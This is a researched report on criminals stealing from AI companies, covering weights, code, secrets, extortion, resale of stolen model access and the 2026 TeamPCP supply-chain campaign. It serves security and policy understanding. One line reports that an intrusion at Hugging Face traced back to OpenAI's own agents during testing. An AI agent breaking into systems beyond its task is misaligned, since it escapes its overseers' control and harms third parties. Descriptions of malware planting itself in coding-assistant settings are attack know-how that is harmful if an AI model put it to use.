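# Criminal theft from AI companies: model weights, code, data and the risk of insider collusion

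## What do AI companies hold that criminals want, and who are the criminals?

Criminal theft from AI companies means stealing for profit from the firms that build and run AI models, or from their suppliers. The thieves copy files, steal passwords or use computing time. They then demand payment to keep the files private, sell what they have, or leave someone else with the bill for the computing time. The harm depends a good deal on how many people already had access to what was stolen, and on whether the victim can do anything about it afterwards.

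### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He still needs computing power and the model's architecture (the structure it had before training), though RAND notes that he might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

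The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day, take up terabytes. They are stored on the servers used for training, research and answering customers, and sometimes at another organisation that runs the model on its own premises. Companies must also guard every checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, often from partway through training. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it gave the weights of its proprietary models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people inside a company should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

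Once a file is copied, nobody can take the copy back. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The press reports RAND cites are about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Source code includes the programs that train, test and serve the models, as well as the company's other software. It is stored in shared repositories, often on an outside service such as GitHub, and on the machines of the people who work on it. Far more people need to read code than to copy weights. After a theft, the company can rewrite its programs, but the thief still has a copy, and any passwords in the code keep working until someone replaces them.

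Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind a model, such as training methods and design choices. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to these insights and finds them harder to contain. The same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in a researcher's memory, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen. Insights can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some insights stay within a small team, while others have to be shared with engineers and IT staff before anyone can use them. A company cannot take back a stolen insight, but the insight loses value over weeks or years as rivals discover it themselves.

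A training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it, so a criminal gang would normally have to find a buyer. The gang could use stolen weights without doing any research, though it would still need hardware to run them.

Training data is the material a model learns from. RAND points out that much of it comes from public sources or commercial aggregators, so the AI company has less exclusive control over it than over the weights. Criminals have little reason to steal text that anyone can download, but more reason to steal data that a supplier has produced to order. The supplier's staff and contractors can also access that data, and once it is copied, the theft can't be undone either.

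Customer data covers the prompts people type, the answers they get, the files they upload, and their account details. It may be stored by the model's developer, by an inference provider (a company that runs AI models for other businesses), or in ordinary office software. In 2025, The Hacker News reported on an FBI alert about two groups that had copied records in bulk from victims' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep information about their customers. Support staff, including those at outsourcing firms, often need access to such records. After a theft, the company can fix the weakness that allowed it, but neither the company nor the customer can make a disclosed conversation private again.

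In security, a secret is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. Secrets turn up in code, on developers' machines and in the automated systems that build software, so more people can often reach them than their owner thinks. They are the only stolen asset that a victim can make worthless. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company did this in July 2026 after an intrusion. OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own agents, which were being tested, so the incident is not evidence about criminals.

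Cancelling stolen credentials only works if someone discovers the theft in time. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to the GitHub account of Salesloft, a sales-software firm. In August, thieves used tokens for Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, to take data from its customers' Salesforce systems, according to The Hacker News. Replacing the tokens stopped further copying but didn't remove the copies already made.

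Live access means accounts and keys that let their holder query a model or rent processors. Much of it lies outside the AI company, since every paying customer holds some. The provider can shut off a stolen key at once, but the computing is already spent and someone owes for it. (Criminals who use or resell such access practise what the trade calls LLMjacking.)

Secrets and live access are the easiest of these assets to reach, but they lose their value fastest, so a criminal who steals keys has to use or sell them quickly. Weights are among the hardest to reach and among the slowest to lose value, so a criminal who manages to get them out can wait to use or sell them.

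### Attackers by the size of the operation

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each category describes the resources behind a single operation, not a group's annual budget.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Who typically operates at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
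| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists |
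| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations the most capable states care about most |

The numbers are rough, and RAND presents the categories as thresholds along a continuum. Organised criminals belong in OC3, and RAND puts insiders there too, although the two groups have different strengths. A syndicate has money, skill and attack infrastructure but starts with no access to the company, while a disgruntled researcher has access and little else. RAND groups them because a robust defence costs about the same against either, even though the specific measures only partly overlap.

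Neither half of the OC3 definition describes a gang that has paid an employee to help, which would have both the syndicate's resources and the researcher's access. RAND does list bribery and extortion among the ways an attacker can get in, so it has not overlooked collusion. But a company that tests its defenses first against outside hackers and then against a lone disgruntled employee could pass both tests and still be vulnerable to the two working together.

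### The groups

TeamPCP is the group named most often in thefts from AI companies in 2026. Google's analysts track it as UNC6780, according to the security vendor Gurucul. MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers, describes a financially motivated group that has been active since at least September 2025. According to the entry, the group moved early in 2026 from ransomware and cryptocurrency theft to stealing credentials with a worm (a program that spreads by itself) and to supply-chain attacks. In a supply-chain attack, thieves tamper with software that many organisations rely on to break into all of them at once.

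In 2022, Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors. RAND also cites the group's theft of source code from Microsoft that year.

ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider also belong to this scene. The Hacker News reported that they joined forces with Lapsus$ in 2025 under the combined name "scattered LAPSUS$ hunters". The ShinyHunters name is associated with phone calls that trick employees into giving access to their company's Salesforce records, followed, sometimes months later, by a demand for money.

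The scale of TeamPCP's thefts is the best documented, because police have estimated it. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports the Australian Federal Police estimate that the group hit more than 1,000 organisations, stole over 500,000 credentials and took at least 300 gigabytes of data. By comparison, one frontier model's weights occupy terabytes. The police describe a very large theft of secrets, but their figures don't imply that anyone stole a frontier model.

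Police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026. They allege that both were "principal participants" in a highly organised syndicate (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido quoted by Help Net Security, instead calls the group hard to categorise and not especially sophisticated. He says it was dangerous because its members quickly put other people's published techniques to use.

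TeamPCP looks like OC3 on RAND's scale by headcount and duration. An undercover Google analyst found about a dozen core members in the group's private chat, according to 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. By method the group is closer to OC2, where RAND puts capable groups when they attack without choosing a target, because poisoned software infects whoever installs it. The damage a group does is therefore a poor guide to how serious an attack it could mount on a single well-defended company.

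### How far to believe them

On the whole, the names criminals use and the retirements they announce can't be trusted very far. Anyone can sign an extortion email with a famous name, and Google tracks the people who send demands under the name ShinyHunters (UNC6240) separately from the people who carried out the Salesforce thefts (UNC6040). The combined Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters channel announced on 12 September 2025 that its members were going dark. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told The Hacker News that such declarations "rarely signal a true retirement". He appears to have been right. According to 24tv.ua, ShinyHunters fell out with TeamPCP over money in April 2026 and gave the police complete chat logs. *TeamPCP (UNC6780)* (2026), a profile by the threat-intelligence firm KELA, describes a similar exit by TeamPCP's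 channel administrator in March 2026. KELA could not tell whether he had left or was only lying low.

Outsiders get things wrong too. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) links the group with the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through open-source software. But Eriksen says there is no sign that TeamPCP was behind the original 2025 attacks, and that it cloned the worm afterwards. The group's relations with other criminals are also uncertain. MITRE lists the ransomware operation CipherForce as TeamPCP's partner, while KELA describes it as TeamPCP's own operation.

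Claims about what a group has stolen deserve the most suspicion, because extortionists and sellers can charge more if they exaggerate. Confirmation from the victim, or from an investigator who has seen the stolen material, is much stronger evidence. Google had such evidence about TeamPCP because one of its analysts found the server where the group kept stolen logins and keys. Google then sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft so that they could cancel those logins and keys.

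### Four kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors and suppliers' staff. A malicious insider acts willingly, for a bribe, out of a grudge, or because he took the job to steal. A coerced insider knows what he is doing but acts under threat. A deceived insider thinks a criminal's request is genuine. Larsen's *Tracking the Raccoon* describes criminals who use live chat to steer support staff to counterfeit login pages; they mostly target outsourcing firms, as a way into the large companies those firms work for. A careless insider may never have dealt with a criminal; he might plug in a USB stick he found in the car park or talk too freely at a conference.

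Collusion means knowingly helping an outsider, or acting together with another insider, to get around the company's controls. Only malicious or coerced insiders can collude, not deceived or careless ones. A bribed engineer and one who typed his password into a fake login page can leave much the same trace in the logs, because the engineer's own account opens the files in both cases.

It is unclear how the four compare in frequency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025. The experts put human routes at the top of their list and singled out employees who reveal things in casual talk. But this is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, and it concerns algorithmic insights, which, unlike terabytes of weights, can be passed on in conversation.

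### Crime, espionage and distillation

A government that spies on an AI company wants the technology or the knowledge, and it usually gains by staying unnoticed, whereas an extortionist has to announce himself to get paid. Statistics are therefore more likely to miss espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled almost four times as many financially motivated intrusions in 2024 as state-backed ones. The figure covers all industries and includes only intrusions that somebody noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Crime is probably still more common than espionage, but nobody knows by how much.

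Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without access to the weights. A competitor can do it with an account and the means to train a model, without breaking into anything. RAND still includes distillation in its 2024 list of attacks because the report covers mimicry of a model as well as theft.

Criminals are hard to separate from rival companies and foreign states, which can buy from them or hire them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a thief who cannot use an insight himself might sell it to someone better resourced, so a theft committed for money could end up serving a rival company or a foreign state. RAND observes that a capable adversary can also anonymously hire local criminals to get at a building or a device, at almost no risk to itself. A competitor that distils a model through accounts bought from thieves is also paying criminals,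 whether or not distillation itself is wrong.

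## How do criminals make money from what they take?

Criminals can make money from what they steal from an AI company by demanding payment from the victim, selling the files to someone else, reselling access to AI models on the victim's account, or using stolen secrets to break into other organisations and look for money there.

Most data thieves don't open with a demand, although extortion gets the most attention. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that in 45 percent of the cloud break-ins Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, the intruders had taken data but made no demand by the time Mandiant was investigating. Another 28 percent showed signs of extortion. Some of the thefts without a demand were espionage, and others were by criminals who had not yet made money from the data. The figures cover every industry, so they are only a rough guide to AI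 companies.

### Extortion

The thieves copy files, contact the company and demand payment to keep them private. They don't have to find a buyer, or even understand what they took, because the victim already knows what the files are worth.

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on criminals and spies who use or target AI, includes an extortion case. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that attackers broke into an AI media generation company and stole source code, prompts, skills (reusable instructions that tell an AI system how to do a job), model scripts and secrets, which they then used in an extortion attempt. A second account, ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, emphasises that the thieves took these parts together. Neither account names the company or the sum demanded, and neither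 lists model weights among the stolen material. A rival with the code, prompts and scripts could probably rebuild much of the product around another model, so the threat to publish could be effective even without the weights.

Google saw several such extortions in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical, and media and entertainment companies in North America and Europe. One healthcare organisation lost a proprietary model and its drug research. Nobody knows how often such demands succeed. A company that pays has little reason to tell anyone, so the public cases probably overstate how often victims refuse.

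An extortionist's income depends on how much the victim fears publication. A threat to publish stolen passwords and keys loses its force once the company replaces them, which can take hours or days. The thief also loses his leverage once he has published everything, so he may publish in instalments. In August 2026 thieves released material from the unreleased video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* daily for a week, alongside a manifesto and a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency). *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers recognised this as a familiar extortion method.

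### Should the victim pay?

Grafana Labs makes software for displaying and analysing data, and names Anthropic and Nvidia among its customers. In May 2026 it refused to pay thieves who had copied its source code. Some reports blamed a fairly new gang called CoinbaseCartel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Confirms Hackers Stole Source Code* quotes the company citing the FBI's published warning that payment does not guarantee the return of any data and gives other criminals a reason to try the same thing.

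The FBI's first point fits ransomware best, where criminals lock a company's files and sell the key. A company whose files were only copied still has them, so it would be paying for a promise to delete the copies. It couldn't check whether the thieves kept that promise, and they could demand more money later.

There is still a case for paying. Publication is permanent, and for some assets even a small reduction in the risk could be worth a lot. If publication would cost a company $20 million and payment would lower the chance of it by ten percentage points, any demand below $2 million looks worth meeting. Extortionists who plan to stay in business also have a reason to keep their word, because victims will stop paying a gang that is known to publish after being paid.

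That last argument applies only to a gang that has a stable name and controls the stolen files. The groups that steal from AI companies often have neither, as the quarrel between ShinyHunters and TeamPCP showed. When a victim pays one member of a loose group, the other members haven't agreed to anything.

The FBI's second point is that paying harms other people, which the $2 million calculation leaves out. Each payment helps fund the next theft and shows other criminals that the method works. So paying can be in one company's interest even when companies as a group would be better off if nobody paid. This is the best reason for a public authority to discourage all companies from paying.

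Grafana's refusal to pay is only modest evidence about harder cases. The company found no sign that the thieves had reached customer data, it had cancelled the leaked credentials, and it is an open-source developer, so outsiders could already read much of its code. A company whose customers' private conversations were about to appear online would have more to lose by refusing. Paying to protect stolen credentials makes little sense in any case, since replacing them works whether or not the thieves keep their word.

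### Selling data and code

A thief who would rather sell has to find a buyer who wants the files, can use them, and is willing to deal with a criminal. Mitchell notes that TeamPCP took proprietary data that it could later sell or use for extortion. Completed sales are private, so it is hard to establish how much such data sells for. An asking price, like the one for code taken from the French AI developer Mistral, shows only what the seller hopes to get.

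Two problems lower the price of stolen files. A buyer can't judge code without seeing it, but a seller who shows enough to convince the buyer has given part of it away. The seller also keeps a copy and can sell it again, so no buyer can be sure of being the only one. Algorithmic insights lose value with age as well.

The likely buyers differ by asset. A fraudster can use a list of customers' names and invoices without knowing anything about AI. The buyer of code or a training method would have to be another developer or someone working for one. A legitimate developer would risk a lawsuit if anyone recognised the stolen trade secrets, so the remaining buyers are those who don't expect a court to reach them, and there can't be many.

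Selling stolen files also undermines extortion, because a company has little reason to pay for a thief's silence once its files are on the market. A thief would sensibly try extortion first, so a public sale may be a sign that extortion has failed.

### Reselling access

LLMjacking avoids most of these difficulties. Criminals sell a working connection to a well-known AI model, and buyers can tell within seconds whether it works. The security firm Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. In the same article, Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, compares it to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. He says Google saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem.

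*The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google and Mandiant published on 2 November 2026, describes a division of labour between two groups of criminals, which Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) sets out. The first group breaks into companies' cloud accounts, most often with a stolen credential. Sometimes the intruders switch on the cloud provider's AI services themselves because the company never has. The second group runs what Google calls LLM Mixers. It collects stolen access from many victims, puts it behind a single gateway and sells subscriptions. When a subscriber types a prompt, the gateway passes it to the real model using one of the stolen keys. This looks to the provider like ordinary use by the victim, so the provider bills the victim.

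The arrangement suits both sides. The intruders can get their money without recruiting and looking after customers. The mixer needs a steady supply of new keys because victims keep cancelling the old ones.

A mixer called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan, supposedly covering the most advanced models, for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. One criminal who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

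Mandiant has seen such bills more than once, though they are not typical. According to the November report, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and some organisations accumulated charges of up to $1 million before they cut the thieves off. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes these figures and adds that Fireworks, an inference provider, counts its own breaches as part of the same wave. In another case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of calls in about 24 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The number of calls is a poor guide to the cost, which also depends on the model and the length of each request.

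The victim's loss is also a poor guide to what the criminals earn, because the victim pays full price for every call while the mixer charges its customers a low flat fee, however many calls they make. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need about 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in a million dollars. LLMjacking can therefore ruin a victim while bringing the thief a fairly ordinary income.

#### Prices and buyers

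Google's September report found that the average price of an AI account on underground markets had more than doubled during 2026. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew, and that demand was concentrated on Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. If the price rose while the number of sellers grew, demand must have grown faster than supply. Collier says that company accounts fetch money and that nobody pays much for private ones.

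The security vendor Kasada reports a sharper change on the criminal markets it monitors. Sales of paid AI accounts there rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed essentially flat. If that is right, almost none of the accounts on offer were selling before. This is weak evidence of the size of the change, because sales started so low and the figures cover only markets that one vendor chose, but it points in the same direction as Google's evidence.

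Resellers' discounts vary widely. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* puts resale at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price, but that figure comes from Techzine's earlier coverage of a single campaign. Jet Night's price is 40 to 76 percent below the legitimate range. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports discounts of up to 97 percent on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These discounts are consistent with the rise in account prices, because a stolen account can double in price and still cost far less than a real subscription.

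Google believes that Jet Night can only make a profit at its prices by using stolen keys. Low prices alone don't prove this, because resellers can also get cheap access by abusing promotions, without stealing any customer's key. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), a service called Poison Claude advertises that it relies on free bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers of its model-rental service. Google had better evidence about Jet Night, because it had traced stolen keys into the service.

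Many of the buyers are criminals who want capable AI for their own attacks and find it expensive. Others may have no legal way to subscribe. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says it is highly probable that some users are in China, where the leading American models are unavailable. Some buyers don't know how to use what they bought. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum members asking each other for help with basic setup.

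#### What holds the profits down

A stolen key has value only while it works. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-in and cancelled their keys. Stolen login tokens also lose value when they expire. A browser keeps such a token after a successful login, and whoever holds it may be able to skip the password. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined tokens that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and that someone posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Only 164 of the 561 tokens for Anthropic (29 percent) had not expired by that day. For Google the share was 94 percent, but a Google token covers all of the company's services, so most of the owners may never have used its AI.

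Some sellers of stolen accounts promise a free replacement if the provider blocks one. Gizmodo's *There's a new black market just for stolen ChatGPT and Claude logins* also describes round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. All of this costs the sellers money, and a provider that finds and blocks stolen accounts quickly raises those costs even if it never catches anyone.

Some resellers may also make money from the data their customers send them. The operator of Poison Claude can read every prompt its customers send, and people who use a criminal service to save money may well paste in passwords, code or company documents.

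Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking from now on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. That seems likely as long as the best models stay expensive. A sharp fall in prices would hurt the resellers, since their customers buy from them to get a discount.

### Using secrets to reach further victims

A stolen secret may be worth more as a way into another organisation than as something to sell. The thief earns nothing at this stage, but he hopes to use the secret to commit several more thefts, each of which he can turn into money by extortion, sale or resale.

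In a case from Google's September report, a criminal broke into a company's cloud systems and used an AI chatbot to help set up an automated attack there. Techzine reports that the attack collected thousands of third parties' credentials in less than six hours. The criminal used the company mainly as a base, launching the later attacks from its computers. Infosecurity Magazine describes another server that Google found, where a criminal used a dashboard to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

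Thieves can also split this work. TeamPCP collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups. It earns less than it might by using them all itself, but a dozen people can't follow up half a million credentials, and the buyer takes on the labour and some of the risk of arrest.

Most stolen secrets are probably useless. Some have expired, others open empty accounts, and someone has to test them all. But a forgotten secret can keep working for years. Google Cloud reports that in late 2025 an intruder got into a company using cloud keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 theft from a password-management provider. Nobody had cancelled the keys in the intervening three years.

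### Are stolen weights worth less than stolen access?

Model weights look harder to profit from than a handful of stolen access keys. With the keys, a criminal can sell access the same day to hundreds of people who need only a laptop. Whoever buys a frontier model's weights needs a large amount of specialised hardware and people who can operate it, and few criminals have either.

The behaviour of criminals so far mostly supports this. Xanthorox, an AI tool for criminals, ran on commercial AI services, according to the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its sellers had advertised it as their own model, independent of the big providers, but found it easier to use the providers' models. Stolen weights also have to compete with free ones, because anyone who wants a model that no company monitors can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights.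 A stolen model is worth buying only if it is enough better than the free ones to justify the price and the trouble.

Criminals can still earn a lot from a small number of buyers. A thousand Jet Night subscribers would pay $720,000 in a year, while one buyer who offered 1% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay $780,000. A small market therefore protects weights only if such a buyer is hard to find, and there are several reasons to doubt that this difficulty protects them as well as it seems to.

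Criminals can also steal the use of hardware. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that suspected Chinese spies ran AI models inside cloud systems they had broken into. Those were open-weight models, according to Techzine, but stolen ones would run in the same way. In a case that Mandiant investigated, an intruder asked the cloud provider for more graphics processors on the victim's account. This weakens the hardware argument for small and medium-sized models. It weakens it less for a frontier model, because the weights take up terabytes and each of those processors holds only tens of gigabytes. An intruder would need many processors, and the victim would have to miss the charges for them.

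A state or a competitor could run stolen weights on its own hardware, and might pay well for them. Both clearly want the capabilities of the leading models. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. But the accusation concerns distillation, which doesn't require stolen weights. Google has seen distillation campaigns against its own models that involved more than 100 million prompts. A competitor that can get much of the benefit this way has less reason to buy weights from a gang. The states with the most to spend are also the best able to steal weights themselves.

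These replies suggest that buyers would pay less for stolen weights, but they don't rule out a sale. Distillation gives an imperfect copy, and a state that wants the exact model might prefer to use a criminal middleman, who is cheap and easy to disown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect thieves to sell algorithmic insights to better-resourced buyers, and the same reasoning applies to weights. Such a sale would probably stay secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened.

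Low resale value doesn't protect frontier weights from extortion, because a thief who threatens to publish them needs neither hardware nor a buyer. He only has to convince the company that he has them. A developer that has spent a fortune on a model and keeps it private might pay more than any outsider, since publication would give the model to all of its competitors at once and the developer would permanently lose exclusive control of it. Frontier weights are protected mainly by the difficulty of getting them out of the company.

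Smaller models are the other exception. A thief may be able to run a specialised model for drug research or image generation on a few rented processors. There are still few buyers, since a model for one narrow task interests mainly the owner's competitors. But the owner may depend on it heavily and, unlike a large AI developer, may never have considered that criminals might steal it. In the healthcare case, the thieves demanded a ransom for the model and the drug research together, so they did not need to find a buyer.

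## How have criminal groups reached AI companies' source code?

The best-documented way to reach AI companies' source code is through software that other people wrote. Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Packages often depend on other packages, and many companies' systems download new versions without anyone reviewing them. This makes popular packages good targets for supply-chain attacks, in which attackers put malicious code into software that their victims use. From March 2026, TeamPCP carried out a series of such attacks, using secrets from one victim to compromise software that other victims relied on.

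### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The campaign began with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run it in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes their code. The pipeline often holds the tokens needed to publish code, so malware hidden in the scanner can steal them.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the Trivy scanner's own pipeline and extracted a privileged token, according to *Trivy supply chain attack* by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the cloud-security company Wiz says it didn't change them all at the same time. The attackers still had access, and on 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on the component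 that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so developers who asked for an old, trusted version got malicious code instead. The Trivy team noticed about three hours later.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program call many companies' AI models in one way, so its users often keep keys for several AI providers on the same machine. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog. According to the official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) circulated, the attack resulted from a token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM's developers say only that they believe Trivy was the origin.

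That token let TeamPCP publish on PyPI as if it were LiteLLM. It uploaded one poisoned version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and, 13 minutes later, a second that started the malware more aggressively. The malware collected cloud credentials, API keys (the passwords that programs use to call a service), database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

Because of a mistake by the attackers, the malware in the second version kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then discovered the attack, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The attackers tried to slow the response by using a botnet to flood the public discussion of the attack with spam, and by using hijacked accounts belonging to LiteLLM's maintainers to close the discussion as "not planned".

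It is unclear how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. But Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, so at least one of the timelines is wrong. At its usual rate, LiteLLM would have had about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but many would have been of older, clean versions, and many would have been repeat downloads by the same pipelines.

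The number of victims is even less certain. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines were exposed. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* includes CloudSEK's caveat that these figures are reconstructed exposure and don't prove that any particular organisation was breached.

### What the stolen secrets opened

TeamPCP next tested which of its stolen secrets still worked, according to an investigation summarised in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). It used TruffleHog, a free tool that companies use to find secrets in their own code. Within 24 hours of confirming that some of the secrets worked, the group was listing the databases, storage and servers they gave access to in Amazon's cloud. It hardly tried to hide, and used names such as "pawn" and "massive-exfil" for resources there.

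On 31 March the AI recruiting company Mercor became the first organisation to confirm a breach through LiteLLM. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the theft, which fits TeamPCP's practice of selling secrets to other groups. Martin also lists the European Commission and GitHub among the downstream victims.

A separate attack at the end of March may have drawn on the same stolen secrets. Someone poisoned Axios, a popular JavaScript package, and Google attributed the attack to a suspected North Korean group. Nobody has established how that group got the maintainer's publishing token. TeamPCP's malware collects long-lived tokens like this one, and Hartman notes that the timing also fits. A link is therefore plausible, but the token could have leaked in many other ways.

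### Why AI companies are exposed

AI companies use a lot of open-source software, much of it new and updated every week. Small teams maintain some of the most popular packages. A company that checks its own code carefully can still install these teams' new releases without checking them, including any published by someone who has stolen a team's publishing token.

Developers at AI companies also have accounts with broad access. One laptop may hold keys to the company's repositories (stores of code and its history), its cloud account and several AI services. Malware on the laptop doesn't need to break into any of these, because the developer is already logged in.

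Coding assistants add a newer weakness because they read settings from files on the developer's machine, and some of those settings can make them run commands automatically. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that TeamPCP's malware copied itself into such files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and for the code editor VS Code. Uninstalling the poisoned package left these files in place, so the malware started again whenever the developer opened either tool.

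Most of this is true of any software company, and it isn't obvious that TeamPCP went after AI companies for their models. In the May edition of its threat tracker, Google describes the group as targeting AI software mainly as a way in. Once inside, the attackers tried to move into the victim's wider network for ransomware and extortion. If Google is right, AI companies differ from other software companies mostly in how much access a developer's secrets give and how fast the companies adopt new tools.

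### The May wave

On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP's worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread through public package registries. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* reports 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. A few of the packages belonged to AI companies, including Mistral and Guardrails AI. Far more came from elsewhere, including 65 from UiPath, which makes office automation software, and 42 from TanStack, a free set of tools for building user interfaces.

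The worm reached OpenAI and Mistral through TanStack. TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It has nothing to do with training models, so a company that guarded only its research software would have missed the worm.

The attack also got past a safeguard called a provenance certificate, which publishers on npm can attach to a package as a signed record of the pipeline that built it. The attackers hijacked temporary tokens inside TanStack's pipeline and published under the maintainers' legitimate identity. Clubic reports that the malicious packages therefore carried valid certificates, the first known case on npm. The certificates accurately showed where the packages came from, but developers could no longer treat that as evidence that the packages were safe.

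### OpenAI

The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the company describes unauthorised access to the limited subset of its internal code repositories that those employees could open. It confirmed that the malware had taken "limited credential material" from these repositories, and concluded that no other information or code was affected. It found no sign that the thieves had reached customer data or production systems, or had used the stolen credentials.

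This is OpenAI's own account, although it hired an outside forensics firm. It is plausible because the worm also searched for secrets elsewhere, and copying whole repositories would have been slower and easier to notice. The attackers reached OpenAI's source code, but no one has shown that they copied it.

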